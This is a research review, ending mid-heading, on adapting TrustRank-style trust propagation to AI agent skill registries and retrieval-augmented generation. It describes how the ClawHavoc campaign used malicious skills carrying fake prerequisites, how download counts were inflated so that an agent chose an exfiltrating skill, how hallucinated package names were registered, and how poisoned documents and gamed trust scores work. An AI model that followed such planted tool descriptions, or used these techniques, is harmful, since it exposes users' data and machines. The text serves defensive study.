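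Unlike TrustRank, this method uses known spam, but it makes the same kinds of errors. Suppose page 5 in the seven-page web is the seed. Page 4, a good page whose owner was tricked into linking to page 5, receives 85 per cent of page 5's distrust. Page 7, which is bad but links to nothing, receives none.

Krishnan and Raj compared TrustRank with Anti-TrustRank on a 2002 crawl of 18.5 million pages from the .uk domain, using 40 seeds for each. Anti-TrustRank found spam with higher precision at every list length they tried, from 10 pages to 100,000. The spam it found had more than six times the average PageRank of the spam TrustRank found. Precision rose markedly when they raised the number of seeds to 80 and then 120.

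The design of the comparison favours Anti-TrustRank, though. The pages had no hand-made labels, so Krishnan and Raj counted a page as spam if its address contained a string such as "viagra" or "casino". This marked 0.28 per cent of the pages as spam. They picked the spam seeds from these same pages, which may well link to one another more than to other kinds of spam. TrustRank also had to find spam by its lowest scores, which it gives to every page that trust doesn't reach, whether or not the page is spam.

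Becchetti and colleagues, in the same proceedings, used hand-made labels for 5,344 hosts from a .uk crawl of the same year and size. They combined several link-based measures in an automatic classifier. With link counts and PageRank, it detected 74 to 77 per cent of the spam, at a false-positive rate of 2 to 3 per cent. When they added TrustRank, it detected 77 per cent at the same false-positive rate. A classifier with all their measures detected 80.4 per cent, with 1.1 per cent false positives. Trust from good seeds therefore added little to what the classifier could detect from simpler properties of the links.

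In a later test, TrustRank did better than Anti-TrustRank, reversing the earlier result. *PageRank optimization applied to spam detection* (Fercoq, 2012) used a 2007 crawl of 106 million .uk pages that came with lists of spam and honest hosts. When each method's threshold was low enough to catch 80 per cent of the spam, 30 per cent of the pages TrustRank flagged were spam, compared with 13 per cent for Anti-TrustRank and 87 per cent for MaxRank, Fercoq's own method. TrustRank and Anti-TrustRank were reliable on their own seed sets, which made up about 70 per cent of the labelled data, but quickly lost precision beyond them. MaxRank uses good and bad seeds together, and its surfer can ignore links that lead towards spam, with a penalty for each link ignored.

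### Topics with many seeds

A seed set can consist entirely of honest sites and still be lopsided. Wu, Goel and Davison, in *Topical TrustRank* (2006), show why this matters by splitting a set of m seeds into topics, with m₁ seeds in the first topic, m₂ in the second and so on. If t₁ is the list of scores that the first topic's seeds would produce by themselves, then the overall scores are

t = (m₁/m)t₁ + (m₂/m)t₂ + …

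A topic with ten times as many seeds has ten times the weight. In their example, a spammer who tricks the owner of a sports page into linking to spam may rank above legitimate pages about image processing simply because the seed set contains more sports sites. Popular topics also attract more spammers.

Topical TrustRank corrects this by calculating trust separately for each topic and adding the results with equal weight. In a small example with eight pages, one topic has a single seed and the other has two. Page 3 is one link from the single seed, and page 6 is two links from the nearest seed, so page 3 should be safer. TrustRank scores page 3 lower than page 6 (0.060 versus 0.085), while Topical TrustRank scores it higher (0.173 versus 0.152).

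Wu and colleagues tested Topical TrustRank on about 350,000 Swiss sites, including 3,589 that a search company had listed as spam. Their seeds were the 20,005 sites in a web directory with 20 topics. PageRank placed 90 spam sites in the ten highest-ranked groups of sites, TrustRank placed 58 there and Topical TrustRank placed 42. When they split the seeds at random instead of by topic, keeping the group sizes the same, between 46 and 74 spam sites remained there, so the topics made a difference. The best result was 33, from a version with finer topics, fewer low-quality seeds and extra weight for seeds with high PageRank. They found that combination by trying variations on the same labelled sites, so it might do less well on new ones.

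An acknowledged drawback of giving every topic equal weight is that spam in small topics ranks higher. A seed in a topic with ten seeds controls a tenth of that topic's trust, so a spammer who tricks it into linking to spam gains far more than by tricking one seed among thousands.

The large seed set also included spam, since the directory's editors weren't necessarily good at spotting it. Of the directory's 20,005 sites, 95 were on the list of known spammers. Gyöngyi and colleagues avoided this by checking every seed, which limited them to 178. A larger set doesn't guarantee wide coverage either. In a second experiment, with 194,000 seeds and a crawl of 65 million pages, trust failed to reach about 80 per cent of the pages.

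### Fake pharmacies

*Evaluating Link-Based Techniques for Detecting Fake Pharmacy Websites* (Abbasi, Kaza and Zahedi, 2009) applied these methods to fake online pharmacies, a kind of deceit the methods weren't designed to detect. Fake pharmacies sell counterfeit drugs or take money and send nothing, so their main victims are customers, not search engines. The study covered 150 legitimate and 150 fake pharmacy sites, along with a surrounding graph of 15.5 million pages and 81 million links. It used 30 random splits, each with half the sites for training and half for testing.

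Each method ran twice, once on the links between pages and once with each site treated as a single point, leaving only the links between sites. The table gives accuracy for both versions, and error rates for the site version. With equal numbers of real and fake sites, guessing would be right half the time.

| Method | Starts from | Accuracy, page links | Accuracy, site links | False-positive rate, site links | Miss rate, site links |
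|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PageRank | No seeds | 60.3% | 53.9% | 0.7% | 91.6% |
| TrustRank | Good seeds | 59.6% | 81.7% | 15.5% | 21.2% |
| Anti-TrustRank | Bad seeds | 57.4% | 70.4% | 6.8% | 52.3% |
| QoL | Both | 74.5% | 92.8% | 10.2% | 4.1% |
| QoC | Both | 88.1% | 95.7% | 6.0% | 2.5% |

TrustRank also worked on online pharmacies, but only when it used links between sites. When it used links between pages, it flagged 74 per cent of the legitimate pharmacies because trust never reached them. Abbasi and colleagues suspect that links within each site caused this. Online shops have many such links, and the fake pharmacies had nearly twice as many pages as the real ones. Anti-TrustRank missed more than half of the fakes, even when it used links between sites.

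The two best methods, QoC and QoL, come from the same earlier study of web spam. They use both good and bad seeds and give each page two scores, one based on the pages that link to it and the other on the pages it links to. Each score is used to compute the other. As with MaxRank, methods that used both kinds of seeds did much better than those that used only one. Methods that use both are probably the best starting point for adapting trust propagation to tools, with TrustRank as a baseline.

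Accuracy would almost certainly be lower than 95.7 per cent in practice. Abbasi and colleagues chose each method's settings by its results on the test sites. They also had labels for half of the pharmacies in every run, while a registry with tens of thousands of tools could check only a small fraction.

There was also reason to expect web-spam methods to work on fake pharmacy sites. These sites depend on search traffic, and Abbasi and colleagues note that their operators spend millions of dollars manipulating search rankings, which tends to leave links behind. Although the methods were being applied to a different kind of fraud, they still relied on hyperlinks, which tool documents don't have.

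## What could replace hyperlinks in a tool library

Tool documents rarely link to one another, so applying TrustRank to a tool library requires treating some other relation between tools as a link. To be useful, that relation must be hard to fake and must satisfy approximate isolation, which means that good tools seldom link to bad ones.

| Connection | Who creates it | What a false one costs | Do good items seldom endorse bad ones? |
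|---|---|---|---|
| Shared publisher | The publisher | A new account | It connects only one publisher's own tools |
| Installs and ratings | Users, or scripts posing as users | Almost nothing | No, people install what looks popular |
| Copied text or code | Whoever makes the copy | Nothing, if the attacker does the copying | Doubtful, since people copy whole collections at once |
| Review by a known organisation | The reviewer | Getting one bad tool past the review | Usually, but reviewers miss some |
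| Software dependency | The author of the tool that needs another | A trick or a takeover | Probably, but attackers have ways round it |

Attackers can nearly always connect their own tool to a good one, so what matters is how hard it is to get a connection from a good tool, or from a person whose choices count heavily.

### Twelve accounts, 1,184 packages

Most registries already record who published each tool, and if one of a publisher's tools is malicious, the rest deserve suspicion. An attack in early 2026 shows how much this inference can catch. It targeted ClawHub, the public registry of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that had just become very popular. The security company Koi (2026) discovered the campaign and named it ClawHavoc. The malicious skills posed as utilities such as cryptocurrency trackers and YouTube summarisers. Their instructions told users to install a "prerequisite"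 that was actually a password-stealing program.

Published counts of the malicious skills range from 76 to 1,184, mostly because the investigators counted different things on different days.

| Date (2026) | Source | Malicious | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Koi | 341 | All 2,857 skills then on ClawHub |
| 5 February | Snyk | 76 | Cases confirmed by hand among 3,984 skills |
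| 5 February | Antiy | 1,184 | Packages in ClawHub's history, including removed ones |
| 16 February | Koi | 824 | A registry that had grown to over 10,700 skills |

The lowest figure comes from *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) at the security company Snyk, who didn't have time to check every skill that their software had flagged. The highest, 1,184, comes from *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy. Antiy counted packages, so it may have counted several versions of one skill separately. The report also covers more than one campaign. One of the accounts it lists published a skill called base-agent, which Koi treats as part of a different operation. The figure is therefore best read as the number of malicious packages that Antiy found in ClawHub's history up to 5 February, rather than the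 size of the ClawHavoc campaign alone.

Antiy traced all 1,184 packages to twelve accounts, two of which had published 90 per cent of them (677 and 390). ClawHub's operators could have removed every package by finding one bad skill from each account and deleting everything else the account had published. Similarly, *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gathered 703 malicious skills from public registries and sharing sites, and 81 per cent came from two accounts. This isn't really independent evidence, because a single campaign dominates the collection and many of its skills use the same fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc.

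The attackers used so few accounts because they had little reason to use more. ClawHub required only a GitHub account at least a week old. If the registry began removing a publisher's whole catalogue at the first offence, attackers would probably respond with a Sybil attack from hundreds of accounts. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had already seen attackers republish the same malicious skill under new names. Antiy does not establish how the twelve accounts it identified were related, so one person may have run several of them.

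Shared publishers are less useful for spreading trust than for spreading suspicion. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) scanned 6,309 listings from ClawHub and skillsmp in July and August 2026. They came from 2,392 publishers, with a mean of 2.6 listings each and a median of one. The largest publisher had 266 listings, and only 19 publishers had more than twenty. The sample left out the most popular listings and the unused ones, so some publishers with one listing in the sample probably have others outside it.

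But even with a complete count, trust could pass from a checked tool only to other tools by the same publisher. To reach every publisher in the sample, someone would have to check at least 2,392 listings, or 38 per cent of the total. By comparison, Gyöngyi and colleagues used 178 seeds for 31 million websites.

An established account isn't necessarily safe either. Some registries fetch skills from GitHub repositories, and if a repository's owner gives up their username, someone else may be able to register it and publish under the same address. *Context Matters* (2026) tested this on repositories with at least five stars, GitHub's equivalent of a "like". Five abandoned repositories behind 77 skills on the registry Skills.sh were open to takeover, and so were two more behind 44 skills on SkillsDirectory. One of them had 159 stars. A new owner would inherit any trust attached to the old name.

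### Installs and ratings

Every install connects a user with a tool, and a registry has far more installs than publishers. If experienced users install a tool and keep it, that is some evidence in its favour. But registries often count installs without identifying the users who made them.

Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes how easily the security company's researchers faked popularity on ClawHub. They published a skill for managing Outlook email and calendars, with hidden code that sent them each user's name and network domain. ClawHub limited repeat downloads from the same address, but it also had a public function that raised the download count without any checks. The researchers called it more than 20,000 times. Within minutes, their skill was first in its category, and over the next six days it ran about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities. When they asked an OpenClaw agent to choose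 a skill for email and calendar tasks, it picked theirs and cited its high score. ClawHub fixed the flaw within a day of the researchers reporting it in March 2026.

Before Silverfort's researchers did this, security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly had pushed another skill's download count above 4,000 on the same registry, he told The Stack. Fixing such flaws doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can also produce real downloads. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, one group published 724 versions of a package, and the resulting automated traffic produced around 50,000 downloads, according to Tenable's *Download pumping*.

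Criminals have used the same methods. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites the security company AuthMind's finding that the ClawHavoc attackers inflated download counts and ratings, and that one malicious skill reached the top of its category before anyone discovered it.

Popularity at the very top of a registry may have been a sign of safety in February, when Snyk's detectors found critical problems in 13.4 per cent of the skills on ClawHub but in none of the 100 most used skills on Skills.sh. In July, however, a malicious skill on Skills.sh gathered more than 1.7 million installations in a campaign that Li and colleagues also classify as ranking manipulation. *After the Party* (2026), a study of ClawHub's growth, found that the top tenth of skills received 47 per cent of downloads. Once the study accounted for a skill's age and when it appeared, download counts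 did not reliably predict whether the skill would stay listed.

Charging for ratings would help only if the charge were high enough. Some markets for AI agents record reputations on a blockchain, where each transaction carries a fee. *AgentValve* (2026) puts the median cost of raising a reputation score above a trust threshold at 0.27 to 5.5 US cents, depending on the blockchain.

### Copied skills

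Developers often copy skills from one another, and a copy is a bit like a hyperlink, since someone saw another person's work and wanted it. *Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) used the edit histories of GitHub repositories to reconstruct who had copied from whom. The resulting network covers about 2.2 million cases of a repository acquiring a skill. It is the largest set of connections between tool publishers to date, but 64.2 per cent of the repositories share no skill with any other.

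The remaining copies are weaker endorsements than they seem. Repositories copy entire catalogues far more often than single skills, and someone who copies a hundred skills at once has probably not read them all. It is also hard to tell which repository copied from which. Seddik's rule identified the correct source for only 26.7 per cent of the 1,534 folders where an installation program had recorded it, because the rule tends to select a large catalogue that had the skill earlier.

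Seddik reports one result that bears on approximate isolation. Skills flagged as high-risk appeared in 28.6 per cent of repositories, compared with the 41.1 per cent expected if the flags had been scattered at random. Risky skills therefore cluster, which is what trust propagation needs. However, the flags mark what a skill can do, such as run programs, and many legitimate skills need to do that.

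Similar content can link skills even in a registry without edit histories. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that compares the descriptive fields, instructions and code of two skills to estimate whether one derives from the other. Among 137,470 skills, it found 1.06 million related pairs, 95.3 per cent of which were between skills by different authors. These pairs give trust many more paths to spread along than shared publishers do.

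But these paths have no direction, so an attacker can connect to a trusted skill just by copying it and adding a few harmful lines. Distrust can likewise spread to harmless skills. Zhu and colleagues started from 938 skills containing code patterns that matter for security and followed the similarities to 6,376 relatives. Only 2,676, or 42 per cent, contained the same pattern. An operator could reasonably inspect all 6,376, but blocking them would punish many authors for having been copied, or for copying a clean version.

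### Reviews by scanners and people

A signed verdict from a known organisation is much harder to forge than a download. An attacker has to fool the reviewer instead, and attackers do this often enough to matter. After the campaigns of February 2026, ClawHub added automatic scanning and began blocking flagged skills. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May.

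Scanners also give conflicting results. *After the Party* compared three of them on 61,990 ClawHub skills and found that they disagreed on 23,702, or 38 per cent. According to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), the disagreements reflect differences in what each scanner inspects, not just random error. An operator who trusted any skill that one scanner had passed would let in much of what the others had flagged.

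People can be fooled too. Li and colleagues describe a test by the company Air Security, whose researchers submitted a skill to an open-source community repository. The maintainers reviewed and accepted it, and every scanner passed it. The researchers kept the harmful instructions on an outside web page that they could change later, and the skill eventually gave them control of more than 26,000 agents.

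Attackers can fake bad reviews too. After ClawHavoc, OpenClaw's founder added a rule that hides any skill reported by three users, and each user can have up to 20 reports open. As Antiy describes the rule, three fake accounts could hide 20 legitimate skills, at least until a moderator intervened.

Reviews have a more basic limitation as a replacement for links. Trust can pass from a reviewer to the tools it has approved, but it stops there unless those tools connect to others. The result is an approved list, which may be very useful but doesn't help an operator judge tools that nobody has reviewed. Reviews are a good source of seeds, but some other kind of connection is needed to spread trust further.

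### Multiplying trust along dependencies

Software dependencies are the closest match to hyperlinks. If one tool needs another to work, its author chose that other tool and suffers if it is harmful. As with links, attackers gain nothing by making their tools depend on good ones, as long as trust passes only from a tool to its dependencies.

But many tools have no recorded dependencies. Zhu and colleagues note that skills usually don't declare them. *Graph-of-Skills* (2026) uses a dependency graph to find skills that belong together, with a version of PageRank that measures relevance rather than trust. In its library of 200 skills, 59 had no connections.

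Honest authors can also end up depending on an attacker's code. Language models sometimes invent the names of software packages, and Li and colleagues describe attackers who watch for such names in published skills and then register them. The next time an honest author's skill runs, it installs the attacker's package. An attacker can therefore break approximate isolation by doing little more than registering a name.

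Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, proposes a trust score that uses dependencies in a different way. Each skill first gets a score of its own between 0 and 1:

T = 0.3 × provenance + 0.3 × behaviour + 0.2 × community + 0.2 × history

Provenance measures how well the author's identity has been verified. Behaviour is the result of an automatic code analysis, community reflects use and reviews, and history records past security problems. The system then multiplies the skill's own score by that of the least trusted skill it depends on, directly or indirectly:

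effective trust = T × (lowest T among its dependencies)

If a skill scores 0.9 and its weakest dependency scores 0.5, the skill's effective trust is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. This is a sensible measure of inherited risk, since a well-made tool can still do damage through a bad component. But dependencies can only lower a score or leave it unchanged, so a skill gains no trust from the skills that rely on it.

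A skill with no dependencies keeps its own score. If an empty record counts as a clean one, a new anonymous skill with clean code and no users scores 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.5. That is just enough for the "community verified" level on Bhardwaj's scale, although nobody in the community has used the skill. It is also higher than the score of the established skill that fell to 0.45.

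A malicious newcomer gets the same 0.5 if its code passes the analysis. Bhardwaj acknowledges that the analysis doesn't cover descriptions that manipulate the model into unintended actions, and an attack through a tool document may require only such a description. The dependency rule can't distinguish such a tool from a legitimate one either, and it gives attackers a reason to avoid dependencies.

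The scores also halve about every 69 days unless the author updates the skill. This is meant to catch neglected software, but an attacker can publish trivial updates, and an honest author may see no reason to update a small tool that is finished.

### A small library scored by TrustRank

In TrustRank, a tool gains trust from the tools that depend on it. For example, suppose a library has seven tools. An expert has checked S, the only seed. S depends on T1 and T2, and T1 depends on T3. N is a new, legitimate tool with no connections. X1 and X2 belong to an attacker and depend only on each other.

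With α = 0.85, the seed receives a starting share of 0.15. It splits 85 per cent of this between T1 and T2, which get 0.85 × 0.15/2 = 0.064 each. T1 passes 85 per cent of its score to T3, which gets 0.054. No trust reaches the honest newcomer N or the attacker's tools X1 and X2, so all three score 0.

Now suppose the attacker gets T2 to depend on X1, perhaps by registering a package name that T2's author had included by mistake.

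| Tool | Role | No false connection | T2 depends on X1 | T2 depends on X1, loop removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | Checked seed | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| T1 | Honest | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| T2 | Honest | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| T3 | Honest | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| N | Honest newcomer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 | Attacker's | 0 | 0.195 | 0.054 |
| X2 | Attacker's | 0 | 0.166 | 0 |

X1 now has the highest score in the library, above the seed from which all the trust came. T2 gives it only 0.85 × 0.064 = 0.054. But X1 and X2 pass trust back and forth, as the pages of a link farm do, and 0.85² = 0.7225 of it survives each round trip:

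0.054 × (1 + 0.7225 + 0.7225² + …) = 0.054/(1 − 0.7225) = 0.195

The attacker's two tools have a combined score of 0.361, which is 52 per cent of all the trust in the library. The seed's low score matters little, because an operator who has checked S doesn't need a formula to trust it. The more serious problem is that X1 scores three times as high as T1 and T2, which the seed relies on directly.

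Loops of links on the Web raise the scores of legitimate pages as well as spam, because good sites often link back to one another. Dependencies in legitimate software seldom form loops, so in a tool library loops would mostly raise the scores of attackers' tools.

### Removing the loop

Because of this difference, a tool library could reject circular dependencies, a remedy that wouldn't work on the Web. Bhardwaj's system already checks for them, because it needs a graph without circles to work out which versions to install. The check has to cover circles of any length. If it caught only pairs of tools that depend on each other, the attacker could add a third tool to make a circle of three, which would still give X1 a score of 0.140.

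An operator could also merge all of a publisher's tools into a single node before calculating trust, which removes the links between those tools. The same step helped TrustRank on the fake pharmacy sites. But merging fails if the attacker publishes X1 and X2 from different accounts, and the ClawHub attackers could get another account by waiting a week.

Limiting how much trust each connection can carry deals with loops more thoroughly. In *AgentValve*, every connection has a fixed capacity, and an agent's reputation depends on how much trust can flow to it from agents the user already trusts. If the connection from T2 to X1 carries at most 0.054, X1 can receive no more than that, however many times the attacker's tools pass trust around among themselves. *Anduin* (2026) applies the same principle to payments. It rates a service by the flow that reaches it from services the buyer already pays,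 and it proves that a Sybil attacker must spend at least a certain amount to reach a given rating.

None of these remedies removes the false connection. With the loop gone, X1 still gets 0.054, the same as the honest T3, while N stays at 0. T2 splits its trust among its dependencies, so if it had ten, X1 would get a tenth as much. But a library with few connections has few tools with many dependencies, so each false connection passes on a lot of trust.

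The remedies don't help the newcomer N either, because it gets no trust until somebody connects to it. The operator still has to choose between shutting out honest newcomers and letting in new attackers.

### The closest existing tests

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of TrustRank, or of any other method that spreads trust from checked items, on tool documents, agent skills or Model Context Protocol servers. Two proposals adapt PageRank to rank AI agents instead of tools. *TrustFlow* (2026) gives each agent a separate reputation for each topic, and *Internet 3.0* (2025) ranks an agent by both how often other agents call it and how well it performs.

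Seddik's study has the most relevant data. Seddik ranked repositories by their position in the copy network before 1 April 2026, then looked at what other repositories copied afterwards. Ranking repositories by past copies identified four times as many later copies as ranking them by GitHub stars, and PageRank did about as well as counting copies. Seddik then fitted a model of which sources developers choose. Reviewing the model's 100 highest-ranked repositories would have prevented 14.9 per cent of later adoptions of high-risk skills, compared with 0.5 per cent for the 100 most-starred repositories.

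This result is useful for choosing which repositories to review, and the approach resembles how TrustRank chooses its seeds. It provides little evidence about whether trust spreads correctly from there, because the study is about predicting which repositories others will copy, not which are malicious. Even reviewing the best possible 100 repositories, chosen in hindsight, would have prevented only about a quarter of the high-risk adoptions. Roughly half of all high-risk adoptions involved skills that didn't exist yet when the reviews would have taken place.

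*Anduin* uses the method closest to TrustRank's, since it spreads trust outward from services a buyer already uses. It draws on 157 days of real payments made through x402, a system that lets agents pay for online services. Payments are better evidence than downloads because they cost money. But installing a free skill leaves no payment record, so the method can't assess much of what registries like ClawHub offer.

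Researchers could now run a direct test, because Seddik has released the copy network and Guo and colleagues have released their dataset, which includes the 703 malicious skills found in the wild. Two accounts supplied 81 per cent of those skills, so researchers would need to keep all of a publisher's skills in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise a method could score well just by learning to recognise those two accounts.

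## Trust propagation tested on documents that a language model reads

The closest published experiments involve question answering. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system fetches documents that resemble a question and a language model writes an answer from them, much as an agent fetches tool documents and a model picks a tool. Anyone who can add documents to the collection can try to change the answer. PoisonedRAG, an attack that Shi and colleagues also tried on tools, adds documents that combine text resembling the question with a false claim. Several research groups have tried to limit the damage by giving each document a trust score and favouring those with high scores.

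Most of these documents have no hyperlinks between them, so the researchers infer connections from the text. A program might connect two documents because one continues the other's discussion, because they agree or disagree, or only because they are similar. Tool documents also lack hyperlinks, so these experiments help show whether trust can propagate through inferred connections.

### Citations inferred by a model

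*AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) aims to protect collections of reports about hackers and malware. These reports rarely cite one another, and when one does, it may only be to refute the older report. *AuthRank* therefore uses a language model, Gemma 2 27B, to score how much two documents have in common, from 0 to 1. The score becomes the weight of a link from the newer document to the older one, as if the newer one had cited it. To save time, the model scores only pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5.

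The authority of a document d is then

a(d) = (1 − β)/n + β × (sum of a(c) × w(c, d)/W(c) over all documents c that cite d)

Here n is the number of documents, β is 0.85, w(c, d) is the weight of the connection from c to d, and W(c) is the total weight of c's outgoing connections. This is PageRank with weighted connections and no checked seeds, so an attacker's documents start with the same small amount as honest ones. The system then lowers the authority of documents past a certain age by 1 per cent a month, and adds to each document's score the average score of its authors' earlier work. For each question, it fetches twice as many documents as it needs, keeps the half with the highest scores, and gives them to the model with their scores and an instruction to prefer high-scoring documents.

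The main test used MS MARCO, a standard set of questions with web passages, and added one to five poisoned documents per question. AuthRank raised accuracy by about 10 to 15 per cent in most cases. Jia and colleagues present these results only as a graph, and by "per cent" they probably mean percentage points. The data had no dates or authors, so the test used neither the date adjustment nor the author adjustment. It is also unclear how Jia and colleagues determined which documents cited which.

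Jia and colleagues also tested five questions about hacker groups on a collection of about 300 excerpts, with ten poisoned passages for each question. The model answered four correctly. For those, the best honest source scored between 0.85 and 0.94, and no poisoned passage scored above 0.33. For the fifth, the search returned only poisoned passages, and the model declined to answer because none had much authority. In another example, an attacker publishes a blog post calling a web domain harmless, then uses the domain to spread malware. The model called the domain benign without the scores, but said it didn't know when given them.

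If an agent declined to use any available tool, its task would go undone, which is usually better than calling an attacker's tool. But a legitimate tool for a new kind of task would look much like that blog post, because it would match the request closely and have nothing to support it. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a genuine first report from an unknown author gets a low score, but they didn't measure how often this happens.

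Jia and colleagues also assumed that the attacker writes documents to match the question but doesn't know about the authority score. An attacker who knew about it could collect citations by publishing a series of posts, each continuing the one before. They suggest starting authority from a small set of verified authors, which would bring the method closer to TrustRank. But this wouldn't stop the model from connecting honest documents to malicious ones, which it sometimes did in their tests because the malicious ones also contained correct information. *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) describes an attack that exploits this kind of weakness by planting text from which a model extracts false relations.

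### Connections that lower trust

Qian, Li and Wang (2025), in *ClaimTrust*, use contradictions as well as agreement. A language model extracts factual claims from each document, and for the most similar claims it decides whether one supports the other, contradicts it or is unrelated. Trusted documents start with a score of 1.0 and all others with 0.5. The program then repeatedly applies the formula

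s(d) = 0.15 × s₀(d) + 0.85 × (P(d) − N(d) + 1)/2

where s₀(d) is the starting score, P(d) is the weighted average score of the documents that support d, and N(d) is the same average for those that contradict it. Either average is 0 if there are no such documents.

Qian and colleagues tested this on 814 political news articles from mid-2017, some real and some fake, which yielded 2,173 claims and 965 connections. Only 1.5 per cent of the responses to their 200 questions contained the expected answer, with or without trust scores. A language model graded the responses from 0 to 1, and the average grade was 0.365 without trust scores and 0.406 with them. This is weak evidence that the trust scores help, because nearly all the responses lacked the expected answer. Also, nobody had written the fake articles to defeat the method, as an attacker would.

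Jia and colleagues rejected two features of ClaimTrust. They found that a false claim could gain high authority if it was mixed with many true ones, and they argued that attackers could use negative connections to lower the scores of legitimate documents. A small calculation with the formula supports the second objection. Suppose two of an attacker's articles support each other and contradict an honest article that has no other connections, and that each contradiction counts in both directions. If nobody has checked any of the three, the attacker's articles score 0.73 and the honest one scores 0.19. If an expert has checked the honest article, so that it starts at 1.0, it still falls to 0.30, while the attacker's articles score 0.65.

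An attacker can get a high score without a connection to a trusted document. Two unchecked articles that support only each other reach 0.87, because the formula averages the scores of the documents that support an article, regardless of where those scores came from. TrustRank would give both articles 0.

### Spreading human feedback

*Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li and Chen, 2026) presents TrustPropRAG, which is closer to the web methods because it starts from documents that people have rated. The ratings could come from users marking answers right or wrong, if a program can trace each answer back to its source documents. Like the most successful methods for detecting fake pharmacies, TrustPropRAG uses both good and bad examples.

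It makes a supporting connection between two documents if they come from the same source or if a natural language inference model finds that they agree. Such a model judges whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions become negative connections. Each connection has a weight w between 0 and 1, and the program looks for the trust scores τ, also between 0 and 1, that minimise the sum of two losses:

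pairwise loss = sum of w(τᵢ − τⱼ)² over supporting pairs + sum of w(τᵢ + τⱼ − 1)² over contradicting pairs

feedback loss = sum of (τᵢ − yᵢ)² over rated documents

The pairwise loss pushes documents that agree toward similar scores and penalizes high scores for two documents that contradict each other. The feedback loss keeps each rated document's score near the target y, which is 0.9 for documents that people rated reliable and 0.1 for those they rated unreliable.

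The best score for an unrated document is a weighted average in which each supporting document contributes its score and each contradicting document contributes 1 minus its score. With equal weights, one supporting document at 0.9 and one contradicting document at 0.3 give (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.8.

Unlike in TrustRank, trust therefore need not weaken with distance. If ten documents form a chain of supporting connections and the only rating is a positive one at the start, all ten score 0.9. Li and Chen prove that a rating's influence has an upper limit, which shrinks with distance, but the influence can stay well below that limit without shrinking. The formula also raises a document's score for contradicting a low-scoring one. An attacker could publish an obviously false document, wait for people to rate it unreliable, and then publish a second document that contradicts it. With no other connections,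 the second would score 0.9. Li and Chen didn't test this attack.

The system ranks documents by 0.6 × trust + 0.4 × similarity to the question and gives the top five to the model.

### A test with convenient sources

Li and Chen took 300 questions from each of three question sets and, for half of them, added false documents written by PoisonedRAG's method. The resulting collections contained 805, 893 and 1,037 documents, and 30 per cent of the documents in each had simulated ratings. With trust scores, 77 to 96 per cent of the documents in the top five were factual, compared with 38 to 57 per cent without them. The share of correct answers with trust scores was 3 to 11 percentage points higher than with the best competing defence.

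Part of this success comes from how the test defined sources. Two of the question sets did not record where documents came from, so Li and Chen invented sources, each containing only factual documents or only false ones. This builds TrustRank's assumption of approximate isolation into the data. They followed *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024), which simulated sources of varying reliability, but trust is unusually easy to spread when each invented source is entirely good or entirely bad.

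Li and Chen also ran the test without the invented sources. The table shows the combined results for those two question sets, with GPT-4o-mini answering.

| How the system used ratings | Correct answers | Factual documents in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 31% | 51% |
| For rated documents only | 36% | 62% |
| Spread through inferred agreement and contradiction | 44% | 79% |
| Spread through the simulated sources as well | 49% | 92% |

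Spreading the ratings through inferred connections alone raised the share of factual documents from 62 to 79 per cent. This is the best evidence so far that trust propagation can help a language model, because the comparison separates the effect of spreading ratings from the effect of having them. Spreading the ratings helped even though many inferred connections were wrong. On MS MARCO, only 65 per cent of the contradictions the inference model flagged were between a factual document and a false one.

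TrustPropRAG still did better with feedback than without it when 40 per cent of the simulated ratings were reversed at random. But an attacker with fake accounts would praise its own documents and report its rivals' rather than reverse ratings at random. The false documents in these tests also weren't written to influence the trust scores.

Li and Chen also tested TrustPropRAG on 100 questions for which real web pages disagreed. It answered 59 per cent correctly, compared with 56 per cent for the best competitor and 48 per cent with no defence. The three-question lead over the best competitor could easily be due to chance.

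A tool library would also be far larger. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a collection of 1,328,233 tool specifications from 17 marketplaces. Rating 30 per cent of them would mean nearly 400,000 ratings. TrustPropRAG achieved much of its gain with only 10 per cent of documents rated, but that share would still be about 130,000 tools. Comparing every pair would also be impractical. Building the connections among 1,037 documents took 18 minutes on one graphics card, and at the same rate per pair, the full set of tools would take more than 50 years. An operator would have to limit comparisons to similar pairs, as AuthRank does.

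### Showing the scores to the model

A system can use trust scores to choose which documents the model reads, or it can show the scores to the model. Li and Chen tested both on MS MARCO with Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they showed the scores, they gave each document a number and a label of high, medium or low trust. They instructed the model to strongly prefer high-trust documents and to ignore or discount low-trust ones.

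| Scores used for ranking | Scores shown to the model | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 28% |
| No | Yes | 35% |
| Yes | No | 41% |
| Yes | Yes | 46% |

Ranking documents by trust helped more than showing the model their scores, and doing both worked best. When Li and Chen showed scores that they hadn't yet optimised, accuracy was 27 per cent, so showing scores helped only when they were informative. *CrEst* (2025) similarly proposes either describing each document's credibility in the prompt or using the scores to adjust the model's attention.

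If ranking removes a document, that document can't influence the model, but a label works only if the model follows it. This difference probably matters more for tools, because a tool description can be written to make the model ignore a low score.

### Similarity as a vote

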